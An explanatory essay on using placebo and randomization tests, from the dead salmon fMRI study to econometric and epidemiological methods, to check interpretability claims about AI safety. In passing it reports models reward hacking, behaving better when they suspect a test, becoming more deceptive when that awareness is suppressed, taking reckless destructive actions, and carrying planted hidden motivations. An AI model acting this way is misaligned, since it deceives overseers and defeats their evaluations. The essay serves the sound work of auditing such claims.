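# Placebo and randomization tests for interpretability claims about AI safety

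## What a placebo test is and which safety claims need one

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Developers now cite its findings as evidence for safety-related claims, such as that a model can detect when it is being tested, or that it has no hidden goal. A placebo test checks such a finding by running the same analysis on a case where the claimed effect cannot exist. If the analysis still reports the effect, the original finding is much weaker evidence. The idea is older than AI, and one of its best-known demonstrations comes from brain imaging.

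### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity and divides the scanned volume into thousands of small boxes, or voxels. The team alternated periods of rest with periods in which they showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They then tested every voxel for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods.

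Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold for significance. Several of them formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. In a living subject, a cluster like that could have gone into a paper as a region involved in judging emotions. (Strictly, the comparison was photographs against rest, so even a live subject's result would have shown a response to the task as a whole and not to any particular emotion.)

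The mistake came from the number of tests. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which states that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Bennett and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.001, which is strict for a single test. But with 8,064 tests and no effect anywhere, about eight voxels should pass by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.999^8064, or about 99.97%. Sixteen voxels is twice the expected number, but this isn't very surprising. Neighbouring voxels share noise, partly because the standard processing blurs the image, so false positives tend to occur in clusters.

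The simplest standard correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would reduce a threshold of 0.05 to roughly 0.000006. The team used two less crude methods. One limits the probability of any false result across all the tests, and the other limits the expected share of false results among those reported. No voxel passed under either method, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

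Many researchers skipped this step. An uncorrected p < 0.001 was the usual standard in early fMRI work, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. In the journal article that followed the 2009 poster, Bennett and colleagues surveyed five journals for 2008. By their figures, 347 of 490 studies in total used corrections, so nearly three in ten reported uncorrected results. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found corrections in 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017, compared with 59% in an earlier survey of papers from 2007 to 2012. It is unclear how much the salmon study contributed to this improvement, since another survey had already found corrections in 94% of papers from 2010 and 2011 in leading journals.

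One scan of one salmon showed that a common analysis could report brain activity where there was none. It did not provide an estimate of how many published findings about humans were false. A proper analysis of the same scan correctly found no activity, so the scan does not show that fMRI is unreliable, though people often cite it that way. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct that misreading. It also reports a scan of a second salmon and points out that a cluster of pure noise can sometimes survive every correction. The best clue that the cluster is noise is then the messy pattern around it, which most published images hide.

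Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix the error of measuring an effect on the same data used to select it. If a researcher picks out the voxels that correlate most strongly with some trait and then reports the strength of the correlation in those same voxels, the figure will be too high, because the selection favoured voxels whose noise happened to strengthen the correlation. Bennett and colleagues distinguished this error from the one their salmon illustrated. Anyone who tests forty layers of a network and reports the best layer's score on the data used to choose it makes the same mistake.

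### Looking inside a network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied the analogy to AI, where researchers have far more places to look than in a brain scan. A language model is a long series of arithmetic steps organised into layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they change with every word. At one layer and one word, the activations form a list, often thousands of entries long, that can be written as a vector **h**. Nobody can read such a list directly, so researchers have built tools to interpret it.

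A probe is a simple classifier that takes **h** as input. To build one for deception, a researcher collects activations from examples labelled honest or deceptive, then fits a vector **w** and a constant b so that the score **w**·**h** + b is high for the deceptive ones. A probe reads activations without changing them. To intervene, the researcher can use a steering vector **v**, replacing **h** with **h** + α**v** while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. The number α sets the strength of the intervention, and a negative α suppresses whatever **v** is supposed to represent.

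Probes and steering vectors usually start from a concept the researcher has chosen, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild **h** as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, has a single meaning. There can be millions of features, too many for people to inspect, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a pipeline in which language models write the explanations instead. *White-Box Interpretability* lists labels that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used for features of Claude Mythos Preview, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A label like this summarizes when the feature tends to be active. The network contains the direction but not the label, so the label can be wrong even if the feature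 is real.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of a heatmap that highlights the ears in a photograph of a cat, leading a viewer to conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic was offering to customers.

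The multiple-comparisons problem in the dead salmon study also applies to SAE features, with larger numbers. If we test each of an SAE's one million features for a correlation with lying at p < 0.001, about 1,000 will pass even if none has anything to do with lying, and some of those will have labels that sound related to lying.

Each of those 1,000 would be a false positive, a reported effect that isn't there. A false negative is a real effect that the test misses. Saliency maps can produce both. Leavitt and Morcos describe methods that may highlight parts of an input that the network ignores, or miss parts that it depends on. They also note that many saliency studies had no clear null hypothesis, so there is no way to say what a failed result would have looked like.

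Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives but also misses more weak, real effects, so a nonsignificant result doesn't mean there is no effect. A small p-value is evidence only against the particular null hypothesis tested, and it isn't the probability that this hypothesis is true. If a deception probe performs significantly better than chance, that is evidence that it isn't just guessing, but it may be detecting something other than deception.

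### Four kinds of safety claim

Claims about what happens inside a model can be false for different reasons, so they need different placebos. Four kinds of claims matter most for safety.

Detection claims have the form "this probe catches deception". A recent, related claim concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Any such probe might be responding to something else that differs between examples with and without reward hacking, such as the wording of tasks that make cheating easy. The paper's title also claims that the models know they are reward hacking. The probe's accuracy alone can't show this, because a probe could be highly accurate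 even if the model had no such knowledge.

A claim of causal control is a claim that changing some internal element of a model changes its behaviour because of what that element represents, such as awareness of being tested. In one pre-release assessment of a Claude model, Anthropic found that suppressing representations of evaluation awareness (the model's recognition, spoken or not, that it is being tested) made deceptive behaviour more common. The model may have been behaving well partly because it suspected a test. However, a change of similar size in an unrelated direction might also disturb the model enough to make it behave worse, in which case the result would not show that awareness of being tested affected its behaviour.

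An explanation claim assigns a meaning to something inside the model, for example that a feature or a generated sentence describes what the model is thinking. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that produces such sentences. One copy of a model turns an activation into text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Claude voiced no suspicion, but the tool's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Claude may have been thinking this, or the activation may have recorded only a strange-looking scenario and the copy writing the text may have added the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training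 does not explicitly reward faithful explanations and that the tool sometimes invents details that are not in the transcript.

The fourth kind of claim is that something is absent, such as "we looked and found no hidden goal". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is "very unlikely". The argument draws on experience with earlier models, the details of training, and the alignment assessment, in which investigators look for problems and report what they find. How informative a clean result is depends on the assessment's power, which is its chance of finding a problem that exists. When Anthropic planted a hidden motivation in a small model, auditors with the new text tool but without the training data uncovered it 12% to 15% of the time, so a single such audit would miss it at least 85% of the time.

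If a method produces the same finding in a placebo test, where the finding cannot be true, then that finding is weak evidence about a real model. A finding that passes the test may still be wrong, because the test rules out only the alternative explanation that the placebo was built to represent.

### When a release decision leans on the claim

These claims now appear in the documents that accompany new models. In the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Reliance on such evidence will probably grow. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work, partly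 because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. This unwritten thinking also makes interpretability evidence harder to check, because written reasoning was one of the few things to compare it with.

Mistakes in measuring evaluation awareness could do harm in either direction. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high means internal readouts tied the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. If the readouts overstate evaluation awareness, Anthropic will discount genuine good behaviour and may delay or retrain a model with nothing wrong with it. If they miss cases, it will trust good behaviour that the model only showed because it was being tested.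 cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, and without one a reader can't tell how serious either mistake would be.

For a detection claim, a false positive looks like the more dangerous error, because the developer releases a model behind a deception monitor that doesn't detect deception. Rejecting a monitor that works is also risky, since the model may be released without one. For an absence claim, the danger is mainly a false negative, where a hidden goal goes unfound. The usual scientific caution makes this error more likely. Requiring stronger evidence for a finding protected brain researchers from false positives in the salmon's voxels, but it also makes it easier for an auditor to report that a model has no hidden goal. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic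 harm from misalignment as low, where it had previously said very low, citing increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

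## How causal inference uses placebo and randomization tests

Economists and epidemiologists worked out most of the theory of placebo tests, because they often have to estimate the effect of something that nobody assigned at random. Such an estimate can be wrong on average, or right on average but far less certain than its p-value suggests. A placebo test can check for either problem, but usually not both.

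The most common reason for an estimate to be wrong on average is confounding, where a third factor influences both the treatment (the thing whose effect we want to know) and the outcome. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, use the minimum wage as an example. States with a high cost of living may choose higher minimum wages, and employers there may find it easier to pass the cost on to customers without losing business. Comparing employment between states with high and low minimum wages would then mix the effect of the law with the effect of those differences between states. A bigger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Random assignment would help, since the two groups of states would then be alike on average.

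Misjudged uncertainty often comes from treating observations as independent when they actually move together, like neighbouring voxels in the salmon's scan. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, write an estimate as a sum:

δ̂ = δ + b + ε

Here δ is the true average effect, b is the bias, and ε is sampling error, which varies from one sample to the next. Confounding makes b nonzero. Misjudged uncertainty means ε tends to be larger than the researcher assumes. Researchers observe only the sum of the three terms, so they can't tell from an estimate how much of it is bias. In a placebo analysis δ should be zero, and if it is, anything beyond ordinary sampling error must come from bias or underestimated noise.

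### Placebo outcomes, treatments and populations

A causal analysis has a treatment, an outcome and a population. Eggers and colleagues classify placebo tests by which of these the researcher replaces, keeping the rest of the analysis as it was. Their running example is a 2018 study by Peisakhin and Rozenas, who found that Ukrainian precincts with better reception of Russian television news gave more votes to pro-Russian parties in 2014. The broadcasts may have persuaded people, or the signal may simply have been better in places that already leaned towards Russia. Peisakhin and Rozenas tried every kind of placebo:

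| Placebo | Original | Replacement | Why there should be no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Votes for pro-Russian parties | Percentage of Russian speakers | It predates the broadcasts |
| Treatment | Quality of the news signal | Quality of the sports signal | Sports programmes shouldn't change votes |
| Population | Survey respondents in general | Ukrainians with satellite television | They don't rely on the terrestrial signal |

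Precincts with a better sports signal were no more pro-Russian than others, and among satellite owners, support for Russia was unrelated to the quality of the news signal. Both results count against the idea that reception was simply better in places that were already pro-Russian.

Changing the date can also produce a placebo. *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026) gives the example of repeating an analysis of a 2021 event on data from another year.

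Placebo outcomes are the most common design, used in 64 of the 110 tests that Eggers and colleagues collected from political science journals. Another 34 used placebo treatments and 12 used placebo populations. A particularly clear example comes from medicine, where many observational studies had found that older people who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who didn't. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years and made the same comparison for deaths before the flu season, when the vaccine had little flu to prevent.

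Vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people during the season, and 0.39 times the risk before it. The apparent benefit was larger before the season, when it couldn't have been real, which indicates that relatively healthy seniors were more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records moved the estimates further from 1 instead of correcting this bias. A bias of this size could account for the whole association during the season. The vaccine may still have worked, but we can't determine from this comparison whether it did.

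The same placebo test can also check whether an adjustment has removed the bias. In a follow-up study, covered by the medical news outlet MDedge in 2008, vaccinated seniors appeared to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the flu season. Once the researchers adjusted for frailty and illness, essentially no difference remained. An analysis that correctly shows no effect before the season is a much better basis for estimating the effect during it.

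Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a negative control. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026). They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. A negative control outcome is a placebo outcome, and a negative control exposure is a placebo treatment.

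The best-known placebo treatments are imaginary laws. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) examined a method that compares the change over time in states that passed a law with the change in states that didn't. Using data on women's wages in 50 US states from 1979 to 1999, they picked a year and 25 states at random, pretended that those states had passed a law that year, and estimated the law's effect on wages. They repeated this at least 200 times with new imaginary laws. A correct test at the 5% level should find a significant effect about 5% of the time.

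On the individual-level data, difference-in-differences found a statistically significant effect of the invented laws 67.5% of the time. This was partly because women in the same state and year share economic conditions, so their wages aren't independent observations. Allowing for this lowered the rate to about 44%. The remaining false positives came mostly from the persistence of wages over time. A state with unusually high wages in one year tends to have them the next year too, so 21 years of data contain much less information than 21 independent observations would. When Bertrand and colleagues invented laws that switched on and off at random from year to year, which removes the overlap with these slow movements in wages, the rate fell to 5%.

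The false findings came from faulty standard errors. The imaginary laws were random, so there was no confounding and the estimates were right on average. The significant "effects" averaged around 2% of wages, which is a believable size for a real policy. In a related simulation, the method reported a significant effect 49% of the time when there was none and 66% of the time when there was a true 2% effect. A significant result was therefore only about 1.35 times as likely with a real effect as without one, which is very weak evidence. Of 92 published papers that used the method, Bertrand and colleagues counted 65 with a potential problem of this kind, and only five had tried to correct it.

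The placebo population with the strangest subject is probably a set of elections without shark attacks. Achen and Bartels had argued that voters in New Jersey's beach counties punished Woodrow Wilson in 1916 for a series of shark attacks that summer, and they reported a p-value of 0.01. Fowler and Hall (2018) repeated the analysis for 20 coastal states and every presidential election from 1872 to 2012. As Eggers and colleagues recount, they focused on the 593 combinations of state and year in which no shark attack took place, and found a significant difference between coastal and inland counties in 27% of them. Coastal and inland counties evidently drift apart for all sorts of reasons, so the drift in New Jersey was less surprising than the p-value suggested. (This does assume that the other elections are a fair comparison. If coast and interior diverged more in the late twentieth century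 than in Wilson's day, 27% would be too high a figure for 1916.)

### When the placebo is imperfect

A placebo test is informative under two conditions: the treatment must have no effect in the placebo analysis, and the placebo analysis must share the bias (or the misjudged uncertainty) that we suspect in the main one. In the notation above, the placebo estimate is

δ̂ₚ = δₚ + bₚ + εₚ

and we want δₚ to be zero, and bₚ to be zero if b is zero and nonzero if it isn't. Changing the analysis is what removes the effect, but every change also risks removing the bias. This is why Eggers and colleagues recommend changing as little as possible.

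A placebo test raises a false alarm if the treatment actually affects the placebo. Sport has influenced politics in other settings, so a link between the sports signal and votes in Ukraine might have been a real effect of sports broadcasts. One study of US gun laws and murders in Mexico used suicides and accidental deaths as placebo outcomes, but gun availability might affect those too.

A placebo test can also fail when the main analysis is sound, because the placebo treatment may be correlated with the real one. Suppose that flat terrain improves the reception of both news and sports broadcasts, and that news changes votes but sports doesn't. Places with good sports reception will then vote differently because they also tend to have good news reception. Researchers can correct for this by controlling for the real treatment when they test the placebo. Eggers and colleagues found that many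 researchers do this, but others don't.

A placebo test can give false reassurance if the placebo doesn't share the suspected bias. Satellite owners in Ukraine may be richer and more mobile than their neighbours, in which case their local ties to Russia might matter less, and the test could miss a bias that affects everybody else. The problem is even clearer in studies of thresholds. To estimate the effect of summer school, for example, a researcher can compare students who scored just below the cutoff for compulsory attendance with students who scored just above it. Researchers often check such a design by repeating the comparison at fake cutoffs, where nothing changes. But the usual worry is that people manipulate their scores to land on the preferred side of the real cutoff. Nobody has a reason to do that at a fake one, so the fake cutoffs would look fine with or without manipulation.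 Fake cutoffs are useful for measuring how often the estimation method finds a jump in smooth data, but that takes many of them.

*Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) explains that a clean control result is reassuring to the extent that an unbiased control comparison implies no unmeasured confounding in the main comparison. A bad control result is alarming to the extent that the reverse implication holds. Neither implication holds in general. Measurement error or missing data might distort the control comparison but not the main one, or two biases in the control comparison might cancel out. Even when both comparisons share a confounder, a small bias in one can accompany a large bias in the other.

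In the flu data, the corrected estimate depends on how the bias during the flu season compares with the bias in the placebo period. If the bias was the same during the season as before it, the corrected relative risk of death is 0.56/0.39 ≈ 1.44, which would mean that vaccination raised the risk by 44%, and that is hard to believe. After the season, vaccinated people had 0.74 times the risk of death, and using that period as the placebo gives 0.56/0.74 ≈ 0.76, a 24% reduction. The bias more likely shrank over the winter than stayed constant, and the right correction depends on how fast it shrank. When a placebo is imperfect, it seems better to report the range of effects under a range of assumptions about the bias than a single corrected number.

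Researchers rarely defend the shared-bias condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, in which 43.5% didn't specify the type of bias they were addressing and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it. They also warn that negative controls can be poor at detecting biases that push estimates towards zero. For example, if a study's records often get wrong who received a vaccine, a real benefit will look smaller than it is, but a placebo outcome will still correctly show no effect. A positive control, where we know an effect exists, is better at finding this kind of problem.

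### Randomization tests

Fowler and Hall also counted how many elections without shark attacks produced an estimate larger than New Jersey's in 1916. They found that 32% did, and treated this as a new p-value of 0.32. The placebo cases therefore replace the original p-value instead of checking it. This is close to a randomization test, which compares the observed result with the results that would have occurred under other assignments of the treatment.

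The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the idea in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) with a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. The woman knows there are four of each and has to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so if she can't tell the difference, she has a 1 in 70 chance (about 1.4%) of choosing the right four.

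With one mistake, she would have three of the four milk-first cups right. There are 16 ways to do that, so the chance of getting at least three right by luck is 17/70, or 24%. Only a perfect performance would therefore be significant at the 5% level. The test has limited power because a woman who can taste the difference but slips once would fail, though using more cups would increase its power.

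The null hypothesis here is that, for each individual cup, she would have given the same answer whichever liquid went in first. Statisticians call this a sharp null. It is stricter than the usual null hypothesis about the average, which allows the pouring order to help on some cups and hurt on others as long as the effects cancel out. The sharp null matters because we only ever see one version of events for each unit, which Athey and Imbens, following Holland, call the "fundamental problem of causal inference". We can't observe what she would have said about the third cup if the tea had gone in first, but if the sharp null is true, we know she would have said the same thing.

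So we can keep her answers fixed, go through all 70 possible pouring orders, and calculate her score under each. The p-value is the share of orders that give a score at least as high as her actual score. We don't have to assume a bell curve or a large sample, because the comparison distribution is the list of 70 scores. If there are too many arrangements to list, a random sample gives an approximate p-value. Any test statistic will do, as long as the researcher doesn't choose it after seeing which one gives the best result.

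As with any small p-value, a perfect score wouldn't show why the null hypothesis is false. She might have noticed a difference in colour.

The calculation also requires all 70 orders to have been equally likely, which Fisher's experimenter guarantees by shuffling the cups. In observational data the exposure wasn't randomly assigned, so the researcher has to assume exchangeability, which means that if there is no effect, the reassigned versions of the data were as likely as the observed one. Epidemiologists usually write this condition as Y(a) ⊥ A, where A is the exposure a person actually had, Y(a) is the outcome the person would have had under exposure a, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Swapping exposure labels between people produces equally likely data if this condition holds, people are independent of one another, and the exposure has no effect. The flu study violated the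 condition because the seniors who got vaccinated would have died less often even without the vaccine.

Exchangeability can fail even when the treatment is random, if the researcher reassigns the wrong units. Real laws stay in force for years, but shuffling individual state-years would produce placebo laws that switch on and off. Their estimated effects would be too tightly bunched around zero, so an ordinary law with no effect would often seem exceptional. Persistence made a large difference in the placebo laws of Bertrand and colleagues, where the conventional test was accurate for laws that switched on and off but badly wrong for laws that lasted. The fix is to reassign each state's entire treatment history as a block. Bertrand and colleagues proposed a test along these lines, which compares the real law's estimated effect with the distribution of estimated effects for placebo laws, and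 found that it works well regardless of sample size.

Randomization tests are especially useful when only one unit received the treatment. In 1988 California's voters approved a large tobacco control programme, which included a tax increase of 25 cents a pack. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) estimated how much the programme reduced smoking. No single state resembles California closely, so they built a "synthetic California", an average of other states weighted to match California closely before the programme. They used the gap that appeared afterwards between California and the synthetic version as their estimate of the effect. By 2000, annual cigarette sales were about 26 packs per person lower in California than in the synthetic version.

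A gap of 26 packs doesn't mean much until we know how large a gap the method tends to produce when there's no programme. Abadie and colleagues therefore took each of the 38 comparison states in turn, pretended that it had adopted the programme, and built a synthetic version of it from other states. Some states were hard to match even before 1988, and a large gap afterwards is unremarkable if there was already a large gap before. So their test statistic was a ratio:

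R = (average squared gap after the programme) / (average squared gap before it)

California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. If each state had been equally likely to get the programme, the state that got it would have had the highest ratio by chance with probability 1/39, or about 0.026.

The p-value here is the smallest that ranking 39 states can produce. With 15 states, the smallest possible value would be 1/15, or 0.067, so even an enormous effect would not be significant at the 5% level. The calculation also assumes that the programme was assigned at random, but California's voters chose it. If smoking was about to fall unusually fast in California for other reasons, perhaps the same ones that made voters approve the programme, California could rank first even though the programme had no effect. The ranking is good evidence that something unusual happened there, but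 concluding that the programme was the cause requires further argument.

Drug safety researchers use a related method to try to account for bias as well as noise. They collect dozens of negative controls, such as drugs known not to cause the side effect being studied, and estimate an "effect" for each one. Schuemie and colleagues, who introduced the method, used 37 controls in one example and 67 in another. The spread of these estimates is an empirical null distribution, and the calibrated p-value is adjusted if the distribution isn't centred at zero. Bots and colleagues note that this reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and that it depends on the controls being representative of the bias in the main comparison. In *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance*, Miha Gazvoda argues for going further and using placebo results in a multilevel statistical model to correct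 the bias and uncertainty of the main estimate.

### What a passed placebo test is worth

A placebo test passes when it finds nothing, but a pass is very weak evidence if the test would probably have passed even if the assumptions of the main analysis were violated. Eggers and colleagues make this precise with Bayes' rule. Let p₀ be the probability that the test fails when the assumptions hold, and p₁ the probability that it fails when they are violated. A pass multiplies the odds that the assumptions hold by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁), and a failure multiplies them by p₀/p₁.

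Suppose p₀ is 0.05. If the placebo test has good power, with p₁ = 0.8, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75 and a failure divides them by 16. If it has poor power, with p₁ = 0.15, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.12. Ten passes on tests this weak would only triple the odds, even if the tests were independent, and they won't be if they all fail to detect the same kind of bias. The value of p₁ also depends on the violation.

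The difference between a significant main effect and a nonsignificant placebo effect may not itself be significant, yet researchers often treat this pattern as evidence that the main result is sound. Suppose the main estimate is 10 points and the placebo estimate is 5, each with a standard error of 4. The main estimate is significant (p = 0.01) and the placebo estimate is not (p = 0.21). If the two are independent, their difference is 5 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is compatible with no difference. Half of the main effect might be bias, and this placebo test would usually fail to detect it.

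Dreber, Johannesson and Yang point out that researchers benefit when a placebo test finds nothing, so they are tempted to report only the tests that found nothing. This is sometimes called null hacking, the reverse of ordinary p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one is significant. Null hacking is also easier than p-hacking, because a small sample or a noisy measure is enough to make almost any placebo test pass. Preregistering the placebo test would help, as would keeping it as close as possible to the main analysis, which leaves researchers fewer choices to exploit.

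Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) propose an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest bias that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the bias is at least m in either direction, and the design passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis. For a test at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the placebo estimate must lie entirely between −m and +m.

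Suppose the claimed effect is 10 points and a bias of up to 2 points would be harmless. A small study gets a placebo estimate of 1 point with a standard error of 4. It passes a conventional placebo test because the estimate isn't significantly different from zero. But it fails the equivalence test because the 90% interval runs from −5.6 to 7.6, which includes serious biases. A much larger study gets the same estimate with a standard error of 0.4. It fails the conventional test because the estimate is now significantly different from zero, but it passes the equivalence test because the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7. Passing seems right for a bias that is real but harmless.

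Eggers and colleagues find this reasonable, though they prefer to teach readers to notice when a test has low power. An imprecise placebo test provides little information under either procedure, and researchers who need a significant result to pass may resort to ordinary p-hacking. Choosing the margin m is also difficult, because it applies to the bias in the placebo analysis, while we care about the bias in the main one. A sensible choice therefore requires some idea of how the two biases are related. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that a small bias in one analysis may accompany a substantial bias in the other, and that no finite sample can prove that the placebo association is exactly zero.

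Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, applies a similar reversal to machine learning. An algorithm that helps with university admissions should predict whether applicants will do well, but it may instead have learned to predict their race or gender. Coston's test assumes that the algorithm predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as one of the legitimate outcomes, such as grades, and clears the algorithm only if the data reject this assumption. In the admissions example, the test cleared the algorithm for gender but not for race. The result for race is inconclusive, because the algorithm may be predicting race or the test may have lacked the power to show that it isn't.

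### How much hidden bias a result can bear

Even a well-designed placebo test can miss a confounder, so it also helps to ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum measures this strength with a number called Gamma (Γ), which limits how much the odds of receiving the treatment can differ between two people who look the same on everything the researchers measured. In a randomized experiment, their odds are equal and Γ = 1. If Γ = 2, something unmeasured could make one person's odds up to twice the other's.

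To see how it works, suppose a study has 20 matched pairs, each with one treated and one untreated person, and the treated person does better in 17 of them. Under the sharp null, each person's outcome would have been the same with or without treatment. In a randomized experiment, the treated person in each pair would then be the one who does better with probability 1/2. Hidden bias of strength Γ could raise this probability to at most Γ/(1 + Γ). Using that worst case for every pair gives an upper limit on the p-value:

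| Γ | Highest chance that the treated person does better, with no effect | Highest p-value for 17 of 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.060 |

The result stays significant at the 5% level up to a Γ of about 1.9. To explain it away, an unmeasured factor would have to nearly double the odds of treatment and also predict almost perfectly which person in each pair does better. We can't learn from the calculation whether such a factor exists, and whether 1.9 is reassuring depends on how people came to be treated. It would probably be reassuring for a lottery in which a few people swapped places, but it wouldn't be for flu vaccination, where deaths before the flu season showed that healthier people were much more likely to get the vaccine.

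## Choosing a placebo for an interpretability claim and computing the p-value

Interpretability researchers can make their own placebos, unlike economists, who can't rerun the 1990s in a California without a tobacco programme. Anyone with a model's weights can scramble them and repeat an analysis as often as the budget allows. The scrambled version is a null model, which is a network, direction or dataset built to lack the claimed property while staying as similar as possible in other respects. Deciding what to scramble is the hard part, because a badly chosen null model can make almost any claim look good.

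The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the claim as a comparison.
2. Name the rival explanation that the test should rule out.
3. Build a null model that keeps the rival explanation and removes the thing claimed.
4. Fix the test statistic, the single number to compare between the real case and the null cases.
5. Rerun the whole analysis on every null draw, meaning every random version of the null model.
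6. Compute the p-value from the rank of the real result among the null results.

### From a claim to a null model

The claim "this probe detects deception" needs a comparison before anyone can test it. A testable version is that the probe separates honest from deceptive transcripts better than an identical probe would if the network had learned nothing about deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (ICML 2026) recommends that researchers treat any explanation as a simplified model of the network and declare which questions that model has to answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. For a linear probe, the question is which label a transcript has, the form is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, and the error could be the share of transcripts labeled wrongly.

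The paper also separates four failure modes, which make a useful checklist for step 2:

- Estimation error is variation between random seeds, datasets or settings. It includes false positives from uncorrected multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the network badly, as when a linear probe looks for something that the network stores in a nonlinear way.
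- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between estimand and claim means that the researcher measured one quantity and made a claim about another, for example by showing that a probe can read a concept and concluding that the network computes it.

Placebo tests help with estimation error and with much of the mismatch problem. They don't help much with misspecification, which shows up as a poor fit, and they can't distinguish between two explanations that fit the real network equally well. The paper calls removing dead-salmon results "a low bar".

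A test most easily goes wrong at step 3. Suppose the rival explanation is that a deception probe responds to topic, because the deceptive transcripts happen to be about money. Shuffling the labels across all transcripts breaks their link with both deception and topic, so a probe that only detects talk of money would easily beat this null. Shuffling the labels only among transcripts on the same topic preserves their link with topic in every null draw, so the probe has to do better than topic alone.

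The choice of placebo can change whether a result is significant. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether measurements of 21 models' internals correlated with how well the models transferred between languages. For one measurement, shuffling the transfer scores across all the models gave a p-value of 0.0001, while shuffling them only within families of related models gave 0.405. That measurement may only distinguish the families. Another measurement was significant in both tests, so the within-family test had some power.

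A null model can also remove too much. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tests whether a language model can work out what an image classifier does by reading its weights. Shuffling everything was a weak control because it destroyed the structure that any reader would need. Renumbering the classifier's outputs was more informative because the classifier kept its structure and accuracy, but its output numbers no longer matched the usual class names. In the single run of this test, the language model still gave the outputs their usual names, apparently recalling them from a well-known dataset, and was wrong about all nine class pairs it interpreted.

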